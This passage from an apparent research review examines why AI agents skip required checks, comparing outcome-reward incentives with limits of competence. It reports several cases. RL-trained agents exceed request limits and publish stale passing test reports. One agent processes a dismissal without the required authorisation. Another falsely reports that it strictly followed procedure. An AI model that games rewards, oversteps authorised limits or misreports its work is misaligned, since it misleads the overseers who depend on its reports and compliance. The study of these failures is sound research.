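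In GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, a penalty for breaking a rule has no effect if every run in a group breaks the rule and receives the same penalty. Advantages depend only on the rewards within the group, so subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

### What training did to one model

Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The task-trained version was rewarded only for its results. The safety-trained version received the same reward, minus 1 if the trace contained any violation. Both versions had the rules in their instructions and were trained without demonstrations of compliance.

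The cleanest comparison uses 24 API tasks, each in two forms that differ only in the number of external requests the agent may make. Each model attempted each form twice, giving 48 attempts per condition. In the table, a profitable violation is one that earned more than the maximum reward possible without breaking a rule. Safe completion means the agent reached the task's minimum goal without breaking a rule. Real work is the value of the jobs the agent completed, as a fraction of the value of all the jobs.

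| | Base model | Task-trained | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low limit: runs with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Low limit: runs with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Low limit: safe completion | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Low limit: real work | .675 | .908 | .689 |
| High limit: real work | .834 | .999 | .965 |

Task training nearly tripled the share of runs with a violation. Difficulty is a poor explanation for the increase, because the trained model's tasks were not longer than the base model's, and it was better at them. Violating runs were also more often profitable after training, at 34 of 36 compared with 6 of 13 for the base model. The incentive explanation predicts this shift, but the shift alone doesn't prove it, because a more productive agent would also profit more from an accidental violation.

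Changing only the reward reduced violations from 75.0% to 8.3%. Under the low limit, the safety-trained model completed .689 of the work, compared with .908 for the task-trained model. Little of this difference reflects a loss of skill, since the safety-trained model completed .965 of the work under the high limit. It used the extra permission when it was available. In one pair of runs, it made 9 external requests and completed .708 of the work under the low limit, then made 17 requests and completed all of the work under the high limit, with no violations in either run.

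Training also produced violations on tasks where the base model had shown none. From a separate set of API tasks, Shen selected nine on which the base model had made 36 attempts without a violation. After task training, 32 of 36 attempts on the same tasks broke the limit, and all 32 violations were profitable. Selecting tasks this way exaggerates the change a little, because the base model avoided violations on some of them by chance, but chance cannot account for a rise from 0 to 32.

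### A minority of conflicting tasks is enough

Shen found that a model broke a limit much less often when fewer of its training tasks rewarded doing so. The study mixed conflicting tasks, whose limit was low enough that breaking it increased the reward, with tasks whose limit was high enough for the agent to do the same work without breaking it. With the same amount of training, a model trained on 25% conflicting tasks committed profitable violations in 18.8% of API runs under the low limit, compared with 81.3% for a model trained only on conflicting tasks. The first model also did slightly more work under the high limit (.999 against .983).

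The difference disappeared with longer training. After 128 updates, a model trained on the 25% mixture committed profitable violations in 97.9% of API runs under the low limit. It also did so in 83.3% of runs on a second kind of task, Allocation, where the agent divides a limited resource between periods. That training used 256 different tasks with eight attempts at each, so roughly 64 conflicting tasks were enough to produce these rates. Models trained on about 50% and on 100% conflicting tasks both finished at 95.8% on the API tasks, though after different amounts of training.

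The ordinary tasks probably failed to keep the model from learning the shortcut because they never reward restraint. The agent is allowed to use the external service freely on those tasks, and it gets more reward when it does. GRPO also compares attempts only within a task, so a good compliant run on an ordinary task never lowers the advantage of a violation on a conflicting one. The ordinary tasks delay the shortcut by taking up training time, but they don't discourage it.

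### How better results can hide more violations

A developer who looked only at results would have been pleased with the task-trained model. On the API tasks, its real work rose from .675 to .908 under the low limit and from .834 to .999 under the high one, and it reached the minimum goal in every low-limit attempt, as the base model had. These measurements are accurate, and the high-limit gain reflects real skill, but the low-limit total combines authorised and unauthorised work. The safety-trained model was nearly as productive as the task-trained model when it had permission, but completed only .689 without it. This suggests that most of the task-trained model's rise to .908 came from requests it was not allowed to make.

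In Shen's Validation tasks, reported scores rose while actual repairs fell. The agent's reward depends on a test report it publishes after working on the software. Editing the software makes earlier reports out of date, but the tools still let the agent publish an old passing report. The base model broke the rules in 1 of 48 runs and the task-trained model in all 48. Even in the version with looser rules, the share of repair work done fell from .926 to .208.

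Retesting the software would reveal the second problem. In the API task, the agent did complete the jobs, so testing the output would reveal nothing. The evidence that it exceeded the limit appears only in the record of its requests.

The penalty also affected the two tasks differently. On the API tasks, the customer lost work that the model could deliver only by committing a violation. On the Validation tasks, the safety-trained model committed no violations in 48 runs and completed .808 of the repairs, far more than the task-trained model, because it no longer gained by publishing an old report.

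Other evaluations have found the same combination of good results and broken rules. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) judged task completion and authorisation separately, and found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of tasks. GLM 5.3 completed almost every task, but in up to 24.8% of tasks it did so by going beyond what the user had authorised. The benchmark did not compare models before and after training, so it shows how well completion hides violations but not what causes them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with deliberate loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, while their scores on standard performance measures sometimes held steady or improved.

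### What carries over to new rules and tasks

Shen's results do not fit an agent that has learned to calculate what it would gain from each violation. Such an agent should break a total ban at least as readily as a limit, because a ban can only lower the best reward it can earn while complying. Shen tested the models on 24 new API tasks with several request limits and two wordings of the rule. The task-trained model committed profitable violations in 68 of 96 runs when the rule allowed a few external requests, but in only 12 of 96 when it allowed none. It had apparently learned a narrower habit, closer to exceeding limits than to weighing up each rule. The safety-trained model committed one profitable violation in 288 runs across all the restrictive limits and wordings.

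The transfer results most relevant to validation steps come from a set of release tasks. In these tasks, the agent carries out some computations, corrects a program and obtains a passing test report. The owner then changes the validation rule without changing the program, and a later review changes the terms of approval. Before publishing, the agent must get a new report and a new approval because the earlier ones are no longer valid. The models had trained only on API and Allocation tasks, so this kind of rule was new to them.

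On 32 of these tasks, with two attempts at each, the base model finished safely in 67.2% of runs, the task-trained model in 53.1% and the safety-trained model in 89.1%. All three did all of the real work in every run, so their outcome scores would have been identical.

Only 6 of the task-trained model's 30 violating runs here earned more than a compliant run could. The incentive explanation can account for the other 24 only indirectly, by supposing that the model learned to be careless about limits where that earned more and stayed careless elsewhere. In at most 2 of 24 runs of a software-testing task outside its training, a task-trained model also broke a rule without earning anything by it. It repaired every component, ran the required checks, and then replaced the resulting reports with hand-written ones. The hand-written reports were true, but the rules required the checks themselves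 to produce the reports.

Safety training gave less protection as the new tasks became harder. When Shen combined the changing approval rules with an owner who withdrew and later restored permission to use an outside vendor, the task-trained model finished safely 45.3% of the time and the safety-trained model 56.3%. When the approval itself created new obligations, the figures were 27.1% and 62.5%. He also rewrote the original release tasks for four other settings, including a warehouse and a factory. Safety training helped in all four, but in the public-services version the safety-trained model finished safely in only 22 of 48 runs.

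### Other agents that learned to check less

Two other groups have seen agents check less under outcome rewards. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), the agents searched the web to answer questions with several conditions. As GRPO training on outcomes continued, they made fewer tool calls and tended to answer from the last few steps of the question without checking the other conditions. They also cited fewer pages than they had after supervised fine-tuning.

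Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, penalized their agent for each check. The agent, another model with 4 billion parameters, asked questions about a simulated patient and then chose an action. Its reward was the value of the action minus 0.03 for each question. In a task about renewing prescriptions, the agent asked an average of 2.8 questions after supervised fine-tuning, and outcome-only GRPO then reduced this to 1.3. Average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but reward on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The size of this drop is uncertain because only seven of the 60 test patients were high-risk and the result comes from a single training run.

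Murphy and Saenz's diagnosis task complicates the incentive explanation. They calculated the best strategy, which is to ask about 3.9 questions per patient, even with a penalty for each question. The untrained agent asked 2.5, and outcome-only training reduced this to 1.8, averaged over three runs, moving the agent further from the best strategy. A likely reason is that dropping a question avoids a penalty of 0.03 every time, while asking it helps only when the answer changes the decision. Training may therefore remove useful checks even where $V_s$ is no higher than $V_c$, if skipping a check brings an immediate gain and the check rarely helps.

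These agents were gathering information and had no written protocol to break. Their behavior supports the claim that outcome rewards make agents check less, but they did not override a stated rule, as Shen's agents did.

### How far the evidence goes

Shen built every conflicting task so that breaking a rule would earn more reward, and discarded candidates where it did not. His results therefore show what a model learns from such tasks, but not how common they are in ordinary training. He expects that real training data contains them and suspects that large developers cannot avoid them entirely. His rules concern limits on resources and the validity of evidence, and none of his tasks makes checks and simulations share a single budget of calls, as the circuit example does.

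All the main experiments use one model with 4 billion parameters, and each comparison involves one trained model of each kind. The margins of error that Shen gives for one of the transfer tests reflect variation between tasks, not between training runs. Chance differences between training runs could explain the smaller effects, such as the 11-point improvement on the combined release tasks, but are unlikely to explain the largest, such as the rise from 1 to 48 violating runs out of 48.

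Larger models can also learn to cheat for reward. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-class model, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 environments they knew to be exploitable, and it learned to cheat. But cheating a grader is different from skipping a check, and Shen leaves open whether the effect he measured grows or shrinks with model size.

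The penalty worked much better when it was used from the start of training than when it was added later. Shen took a model that had already learned to break the rules and continued training it, either with task reward alone or with the penalty. With task reward alone, the model broke the rules in 44 of 48 API runs, 43 of 48 Allocation runs and 46 of 48 runs on a reworded version of Allocation. With the penalty, the counts were 34, 31 and 35. The penalised model did about as much authorised work as the unpenalised one on the API tasks and more on the rest, but it still broke the rules in most of its runs. The model trained with the penalty from the start broke them in only 4 of 48 runs, though on a different set of API tasks.

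GRPO may be part of the reason. If an agent breaks the rules in 90% of its runs and each group has eight runs, about 43% of groups contain no compliant run. The penalty cancels out in those groups, and any remaining differences in reward favour the rule-breaking run with the best outcome.

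## The view that agents skip steps because long procedures are hard for them

An agent can break a protocol without gaining anything. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) describes two such cases, both involving Qwen3-32B, which had access to written guides for particular kinds of task. On one task, it chose the right guide but put the request to load it in the same message as its reasoning and plan. The software did not accept that format, so the agent worked without the guide. On another task, it loaded the guide, got a missing-file error at the first step, and never tried the guide's fallback steps. Some of the violations that Shen found also earned no extra reward.

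The competence explanation is that agents usually skip steps because long procedures are hard for them to follow. To follow a protocol, an agent has to find the rules that apply, remember them over many calls, keep track of what it has already done, and write each call correctly. It can fail at any of these, and a longer procedure gives it more chances to fail. If this explanation is right, getting agents to skip fewer steps requires more capable agents or simpler procedures, and changing the reward helps only if it teaches the agent how to carry out the procedure.

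### Which calls agents leave out

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents follow written manuals. For each task, a language model read part of a manual and wrote a request, such as ordering a monitor, and a list of checks on the agent's trace. A check can require a tool call, forbid one, or set the order of two. For example, if the monitor is in stock, the agent must look up the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the monitor, and must not create a purchase order.

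Since a language model can write bad checks, the model also wrote a separate formal description of the same rules, stating when the agent may use each tool and what the tool changes. A logic solver then searched for sequences of up to 16 calls that passed the checks but broke the description. Any such sequence revealed an error in the checks or the description, which the model then tried to repair. A second search looked for checks that were too strict. The solver can show that the two versions agree but not that they match the manual. Anand and colleagues also inspected the remaining tasks by hand, and they kept 285 tasks in six domains.

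Six models attempted every task five times and failed 10,895 checks in total.

| Reason for the failure | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent never made a call that an ordering rule depends on | 18% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted options | 1% |

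Agents most often left out lookups. In the shop tasks they failed to look up an item's details 615 times, and in the office purchasing tasks they failed to check the inventory 449 times. Many of the forbidden calls probably come from the same mistakes, since an agent that creates a purchase order without checking the inventory can be marked down for both a missing call and a forbidden one. The 58% also includes calls to the right tool with the wrong arguments, so the share skipped altogether is somewhat lower.

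Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent made a change before looking anything up. In the airline tasks, Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, never did this. Among the models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 did it in 30.0% of attempts and Gemma 4 in 15.5%. Anand and colleagues attribute Qwen3.6's lead on the airline and shop tasks to its habit of looking things up first. This is a weak explanation for the shop tasks, where Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never made a change before a lookup either.

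This measure misses some skipped lookups. In one shop task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that was no longer open to changes. In all five of its attempts, Qwen3.6 made six lookups and correctly left the order unchanged. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 looked up the order and immediately tried to change it, also in all five attempts. These runs were not counted because they included one lookup. Skipping the other lookups did not help the models, because the manual forbade the change they tried to make.

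This is good evidence for the competence explanation, but only in cases where the skipped lookup mattered. In *MANTRA*, a run succeeds if it passes every check, and the result isn't scored separately, so we can't tell how often an agent skipped a lookup and still did what the customer wanted.

The smaller models were also inconsistent. In one domain, Qwen3 passed 72.1% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 23.3% in all five. So on almost half the tasks, it followed the manual in some attempts but not others. These failures look more like lapses than a fixed inability to follow the rules.

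### What happens as procedures get longer

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested the effect of procedure length without tools or manuals. In each problem, the model received two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps, such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and had to give the last value. The researchers ran 15 models on 55,000 problems of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest problems to 20% on the longest. Longer procedures can also produce larger numbers, but this does not fully explain the drop, because accuracy still fell when every value stayed below 100, from 59.6% on problems of 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% on problems of 85 to 95 steps.

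Accuracy would have fallen much faster if every step carried the same independent chance of error. A 95-step problem is as long as 19 five-step problems, so a model that got 63% of the short ones right would get only

$$0.63^{19} \approx 0.0002$$

of the long ones right, or 0.02%. The actual figure is higher at least partly because the average combines strong models with weak ones, and easy additions with hard divisions. It does not describe how any single model declines.

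Ten of the models usually showed their working, so Panda and colleagues could check each step. They counted a step as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier values, so one slip did not count against later steps. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% on the shortest problems to 28% on the longest. The first error was most often arithmetic, but errors in keeping track of the procedure, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors. Models also failed more often to give any readable answer. These failures made up 28.8% of wrong answers on the shortest problems and 43.1% on the longest.

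Only some of this applies to skipped validation. An agent with a calculator tool can avoid most arithmetic slips, and calling `validate` is easier than dividing two long decimals. A skipped step was the first error in 0.2% to 17.8% of problems, depending on the model. Panda and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to tool use.

Their results also show that a missing step does not prove inability. The model with the highest overall accuracy, gpt-oss-120b, got 60% of problems right but wrote down intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs. The prompt asked for the intermediate steps but also said that the output must contain only the answer, so the omissions were not clearly disobedience.

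### Warning an agent or ending its run

Elkoussy and Perez tested agents on procedures that do require tools. Their 12 kinds of procedure use loops, branches and lists, and the reference solutions take 2 to 50 calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have uninformative names such as `tool_a`, so an agent can't rely on prior knowledge of a subject. Seven models each made 360 runs in each of three conditions.

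Without any intervention, every model complied least with the ordering requirements. The models passed 11% to 69% of the checks on the order of the whole sequence, but at least 86% of the checks on how many times they called each tool. In *MANTRA*, by contrast, wrong order caused only 2% of failures. A likely reason for the difference is that the agents in *MANTRA* had to work out from a manual which lookups they needed, while Elkoussy and Perez spelled out the calls and then checked the sequence strictly.

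In the warning condition, a gate blocked the call and returned the reason, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it exactly. In the stopping condition, the gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: none / warning / stopping | Accuracy: none / warning / stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | .617 / .717 / .623 | 32.5% / 30.0% / 27.5% |
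| Gemma-4-31B | .789 / .961 / .877 | 50.8% / 91.1% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | .874 / .829 / .799 | 43.3% / 40.3% / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | .596 / .867 / .530 | 55.6% / 78.6% / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | .909 / .896 / .937 | 98.9% / 84.2% / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .735 / .823 / .739 | 94.4% / 71.1% / 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | .831 / .891 / .724 | 82.8% / 76.7% / 59.7% |

Warnings raised compliance in five of the seven models. Part of this increase is automatic because a blocked call never runs, so accuracy is a better test of the two explanations. Blocking violations should lower accuracy if an agent breaks rules because doing so gets better results, whereas warnings should raise accuracy if the agent has lost track of the procedure.

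Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fit the competence explanation very well. Their accuracy rose by 40 and 23 percentage points, and their compliance rose too. Accuracy fell in the other five models, though the drops for Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-Next-80B are small enough to be chance. The three models that had been most accurate lost between 6 and 23 points. Results differed widely between models, even though the average gain across all seven was about 2 points.

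When a call was blocked with a warning about the order of the sequence, the agents repeated it only about 1% of the time. Agents trying to take a shortcut might have repeated it more often, although they would have had little reason to if they didn't know that a repeated call would go through. More than three-quarters of these warnings went to one model, Gemma-4-26B, so the 1% rate is weak evidence about the other models.

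Ending the run lowered accuracy in all seven models and compliance in three. If a model improves with warnings but not under the threat of stopping, Elkoussy and Perez take this to mean that it makes mistakes it can correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the clearest example, with compliance of .867 when it could keep trying and .530 when the gate could end its run. *MENTOR* (2026) is further evidence that guidance helps weaker models. Its gate also directs the agent towards requirements it has not yet met, and with this help, small open models complied better than proprietary models without it.

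Elkoussy and Perez tested agents at five difficulty levels, with longer procedures at each level. The easiest took about 3 to 10 calls and the hardest took as many as 50. Accuracy generally fell as procedures got longer, but compliance typically changed by less than 5 points, which does not fit well with the competence explanation. Compliance may have changed little because the score depends on the share of the rules that an agent breaks, not on the number of mistakes.

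### When training raises compliance and accuracy together

Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow procedures. They used GRPO on 300 short examples, most of which needed 3 to 7 calls, with 16 attempts at each. Half the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the answer, and a quarter from how closely the trace matched the reference solution.

With training, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Before training, the model had been cycling through the tools without making progress. This is hard to explain as a useful shortcut, since the model was not saving effort by leaving out calls.

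Ending these loops explains only part of the improvement. On two kinds of procedure that Elkoussy and Perez had kept out of training, the model made about 6 calls per run both before and after, but its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. Accuracy also rose from 23.1% to 61.5% on familiar procedures whose tools had new names. The model had apparently learned something general about carrying out procedures.

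The competence explanation predicts that compliance and accuracy will rise together, because an agent that gets better at following the steps should also reach the right answer more often. The incentive explanation does not predict this for tasks where breaking the rules earns more reward. Both measures rose in Elkoussy and Perez's experiment, but this was partly because training also rewarded correct answers. They did not train a comparison model on compliance alone or on answers alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain in accuracy came from better compliance.

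Their tasks also differ from the circuit example because the procedure is the method for calculating the answer, so an agent loses little by following it. In the circuit example, validation uses calls that the agent could otherwise use for simulation, and training it to validate more reliably would not change that.

Training did not improve both scores on every kind of procedure. On one that required nested loops, the model got 6 of 7 problems right before training and 1 of 7 afterwards, and its compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez think the untrained model had passed by producing very short traces without ever carrying out the loop. On another procedure, compliance fell from 0.707 to 0.505, while the number of correct answers rose from 0 to 1 out of 18.

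### Capable models that still break the rules

The competence explanation fits DeepSeek-V4-Pro worst of the seven models. Without intervention, the model gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs, but its compliance was only 0.735. It passed 95.0% of the checks on the number of calls and 96.1% of those on exact arguments, so it could clearly meet most of the procedure's requirements. But it passed only 15.3% of the checks on the order of the whole sequence.

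Warnings raised the model's score on whole-sequence order to 66.4%, so it was able to follow the order much more often than it did without them. But its score on exact arguments fell to 76.2%, and it took the correct branch less often. The warnings seem to have disrupted a method that was working. The interruptions themselves could have caused the new mistakes, so these declines don't show that the model had been breaking the order to improve its results.

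Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts when following every step takes a lot of work, for example by sending several calls at once when they should wait for each result. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that agents that do simple arithmetic without a required calculator may treat the call as unnecessary and skip it to save time or text. Both explanations are closer to a preference for less work than to inability, although neither group tested whether the models had learned such a preference from a reward.

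Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, found a similar difference between weak and strong models. They gave four models written procedures from 13 areas of business, either all at once or one step at a time. Ministral 3, which has 8 billion parameters, called at least half of the expected tools in 76% of runs when given the whole procedure and in 95% when given one step at a time. The share of runs that met this threshold and were also correct rose from 61.0% to 67.5%. The three stronger models also used the expected tools more often when given one step at a time, but their overall accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points.

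The result for Ministral supports the idea that small models have trouble reconstructing a procedure from a long document. However, the step-by-step version not only shortened the instructions but also withheld each step until the agent reported finishing the previous one, and added advice on how to carry out the steps. The measure of compliance is also lenient, since it requires only half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, two of the stronger models did worse with step-by-step instructions.

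Difficulty explains little in one area, vetting businesses. When the models received the whole procedure, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that used none of the required tools, including 48% for Kimi K2.5, the strongest model. Clearer instructions could even make skipping more common. When Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures to name the exact tools and thresholds, DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 82.6%. The share of its correct answers reached without following the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the added detail let the model infer some answers without calling the tools.

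Difficulty can also create an incentive to skip. Suppose a protocol requires ten checks, and each has an independent 2% chance of confusing the agent so badly that the run fails. If nothing else goes wrong, a compliant agent succeeds in

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

or 82% of runs. An agent that skips all ten checks fails only when one of them would have caught a real fault. If that happens in fewer than 18% of runs, skipping gives better results, and an outcome reward will favour it. The agent then skips checks because it is rewarded for doing so, but the reward exists only because it is bad at carrying them out.

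### Telling inability from preference in one model

Individual traces sometimes show which explanation is right. *HANDBOOK.md* describes a case in which a vice president ordered an agent running on GPT-5.5 to dismiss an employee. The company's handbook required written authorisation from one of two other people. In one run the agent searched for that authorisation, so it had not forgotten the rule, but it processed the dismissal even though it found none. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports similar cases, in which models correctly identified a constraint and then gave reasons for proceeding anyway.

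Claude Opus 4.8 made a different kind of mistake while checking who had approved a $7,500 expense. It found a message from the junior analyst who had incurred the cost, but later in its reasoning it misidentified the analyst as the finance controller and cleared the expense. *HANDBOOK.md* argues that the model did not lack the capability, because it had found every fact it needed. But remembering facts correctly is part of carrying out a long procedure, so the case fits the competence explanation fairly well.

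Other traces fit both explanations. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent a request to an insurer without opening the patient's laboratory result, which had expired the day before. It then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by varying the length of the protocol and the gain from skipping independently, using the same model. In the circuit example, the protocol could require one check per design or eight. The checks could have a separate allowance of calls or use up calls that the agent needs for simulations.

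| | Checks have their own budget | Checks use up simulations |
|---|---|---|
| **One check per design** | Few skipped checks under either explanation | More skipped checks if the cause is preference |
| **Eight checks per design** | More skipped checks if the cause is inability | More skipped checks under either explanation |

The experimenter would have to adjust the shared budget so that eight checks did not use up more simulations than one. A mistake in a check should also not end the run, or the agent could gain by skipping difficult checks even when the checks have their own budget. Shen varied whether the agent gained by breaking a rule but kept the work the same, and Panda and colleagues varied the length of a procedure but gave the agent nothing to gain by skipping steps, so neither experiment varied both.

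Another test is to copy a run just before the agent simulates an unchecked design, and ask the copy which designs have passed and what the protocol requires next. Wrong answers would suggest that the agent had lost track of the procedure. If the answers were right and the original run skipped the check anyway, forgetting would be an unlikely cause. The copy is needed because asking the original agent could remind it to validate.

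The kinds of mistakes an agent makes also help show why it skips steps. An agent that loses its place should sometimes waste calls by validating the same design twice or validating the wrong one, while an agent that skips checks to get more simulations should mostly make mistakes that save calls.

Reminders are harder to interpret. A message that c4 has not passed validation would help an agent that had forgotten, but it could also suggest that someone is watching. The experimenter could compare this reminder with a message that mentions monitoring but not the missing check. If only the reminder helps, the agent had probably lost track of the check, whereas if both messages help equally, it probably knew about the check and was choosing to skip it.

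## Whether a skipped check matters when the result is good

People disagree about whether anything has gone wrong when an agent forgets a check, or chooses to skip it, and the result is still good. On the outcome view, a step that does not improve the result is overhead, and a badly chosen protocol makes the work worse. On the procedure view, following the procedure is part of doing the task correctly, because checks guard against cases that do not show up in the score. Cao and colleagues build the procedure view into their scoring.

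### A protocol that made the work worse, and one that helped

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes a language for specifying software-development procedures and an engine that runs them. Prifti and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in which hidden tests decide whether the agent's fix works. An early, general-purpose protocol led the agent to write a specification before it changed any code. The agent then fixed fewer bugs, because it wrote larger patches and larger patches passed the tests less often. They give no figure for the drop, so this evidence is weaker than the rest of their study, but it is a case in which the agent would have done better to ignore the protocol.

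They then wrote a protocol with the opposite aim, which required the agent to make the smallest change that fixed the reported failure and leave unrelated files alone. The language requires some check before every coding step, so they used a validator that passes everything. An evaluator who only counted validation steps would score this empty check as compliance.

The main experiment compared three versions of the task. In the first, the agent received only the bug report. In the second, it also received a description of the method. The third added an inspection, in which a language model examined each patch and sent it back if it was too large or changed the wrong places, for up to four attempts. The table gives the share of bugs fixed.

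| Model and sample | Bugs | Report only | Method in the prompt | Method executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sample 1 | 94 | 59.6% | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sample 2 | 96 | 49.0% | 53.1% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sample 1 | 98 | 50.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sample 3 | 191 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 67.0% |

Describing the method made no reliable difference, but executing it raised the share of bugs fixed by 9.5 to 22.4 percentage points over the report alone. Prifti and colleagues summarise the gain as 14 to 22 points, which leaves out the 9.5-point gain in the first row, a result that could be chance (p = 0.064).

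The written description may have performed poorly because agents didn't follow it, not because the method was bad. Agents in the executed version had read the same description, yet 40% to 90% of tasks, depending on the run, still needed at least one correction. Agents that only read the description probably departed from it about as often. The executed version also allowed more attempts, and no version allowed extra attempts without the inspection, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

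A plain loop of inspection and retry did about as well as the engine. On the largest sample, the loop fixed 59.7% of bugs and the engine fixed 60.7%. Agents given the method in the prompt fixed 49.2%, and those given only the report fixed 49.7%. The engine's audit log and unforgeable approvals did not measurably improve the score. Prifti and colleagues expected this because they had set the engine to send work back but never to stop it. These figures come from a second scoring of the sample, which reduced the engine's lead over the report alone from 16.7 points to 11.0, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

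With gpt-oss-20b, a much weaker model, the agent fixed 9.1% of bugs from the report alone, 19.2% with the method in the prompt, and 14.1% with the method executed. It used up all its correction rounds on 47 of 99 tasks, and telling an agent that its patch is too large does not help much if it can't write a better one.

The study supports the outcome view in one respect. A step needs to be justified by its results, and it may help one agent but not another. But the study does not settle the disagreement, because the inspection raised the score, so a developer who cared only about results would keep it, as would an agent trained on outcomes. Checks that leave the score unchanged or lower it are harder cases.

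### Whether demanding a protocol lowers quality

A protocol might also do harm by distracting the agent, even if each step is easy. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* with a very light rule. The agent had to end certain messages with a tag showing its progress on the task. Software could use the tag to decide whether to continue or stop.

One study replayed scripted conversations under two sets of instructions that differed only in the paragraph requiring a tag. It covered nine deployments (a deployment is a model together with its settings) and 10,800 places in the conversations. A program measured quality by checking each reply for words that a useful reply would contain. Requiring the tag made no detectable difference to quality for six deployments, improved it for two, and lowered it by 6.5 points for the other.

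So the tag did no consistent harm, but the measure covers only turns in which the agent wrote to the user. The rule made two deployments less likely to write at all, by 15.8 and 10.3 points, because they called a tool instead. A tag also takes only a few words, so we can't tell from this result what happens when a protocol uses up half of an agent's calls, as it does in the circuit example.

Wang and colleagues also ran agents on complete tasks and checked whether they had done the work. The completion rate was 13.0 points lower in a system that relied on tags than in one that ended the run when the agent stopped calling tools. In the tag system, 22.7% of runs ended because a tag was missing. The two systems differed in both their instructions and their stopping rule, so we cannot tell which difference caused the loss. Still, a protocol that does not harm the agent's writing can be part of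 a system that completes fewer tasks.

Leaving out a tag would seldom make a reply worse for the person reading it. In one comparison, between 91% and 100% of the replies without a required tag still passed the quality measure. The tags matter to the software that reads them, but they were not always accurate. On τ²-bench, tags from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at least 90.6% of the time before the models had changed anything, but only 5.8% to 11.5% of the time in the middle of a task. One GPT-5.5 run succeeded even though both of its mid-task tags were wrong.

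A wrong report can also end a task too early. In another τ²-bench run, the agent had to restore a connection to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5 but still called the tool that marks the task as finished, which ended the run.

### Right answers without the required reading

The code-repository experiment by Elkoussy and Perez gives better evidence for the procedure view, because agents that skipped the required step often still answered correctly. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where to find particular functions and classes in 16 open-source Python repositories, with ten questions per repository. The agents could list directories and open files, and were told to read the source code and not rely on memory.

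An answer counted as supported only if every specific name in it, such as the name of a file or function, came from a file the agent had opened. The results under the ordinary instructions were as follows.

| Model | Correct | Supported | Correct and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 51.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but none of their correct answers was supported. A user who saw only those answers would have had no reason to complain.

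Across the three models, accuracy fell from 52.0% on the most popular repositories to 24.0% on the least popular. Among the unsupported answers, about 66% were correct on the popular repositories and 27% on the obscure ones. This fits the idea that the models answer partly from memory and remember less about code they saw less often in training. A grader who tested them only on famous libraries would greatly overestimate how safe it was to skip the reading.

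An appendix to the paper contradicts the main text by giving 52.0% as the figure for the least popular repositories. The run counts support the main text, because the 52.0% comes from 300 runs, or five repositories at 60 runs each, and the popular group has exactly five. Elkoussy and Perez also say they cannot separate a repository's popularity from its size and complexity. Size alone probably does not explain the fall, since the popular group includes very large libraries such as pandas and NumPy.

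For example, in one run Qwen3.5-9B was asked where Matplotlib defines a function called `print_progress`. It listed three directories, opened no files, and wrongly named the package's main file. The function was in a maintenance folder that the agent had never looked at.

The support rule only roughly tests whether an agent read the files. A long answer fails if it contains a single unsupported name, so the larger models may have sometimes opened the right file despite their zeros in the table. A wrong answer can also pass. Qwen3.5-9B often opened the wrong file and then named it, so its answer was fully supported but wrong.

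Stricter instructions told the agents to answer from what they had read or admit that they did not know. Under these instructions, Qwen3.5-397B opened about seven more files per run and its accuracy rose by 10 points, to 59.7%, while the other two models became slightly less accurate. For Qwen3.5-397B, the extra reading would also be preferable on the outcome view, because it came with better answers.

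### Failing the task instead of breaking the rule

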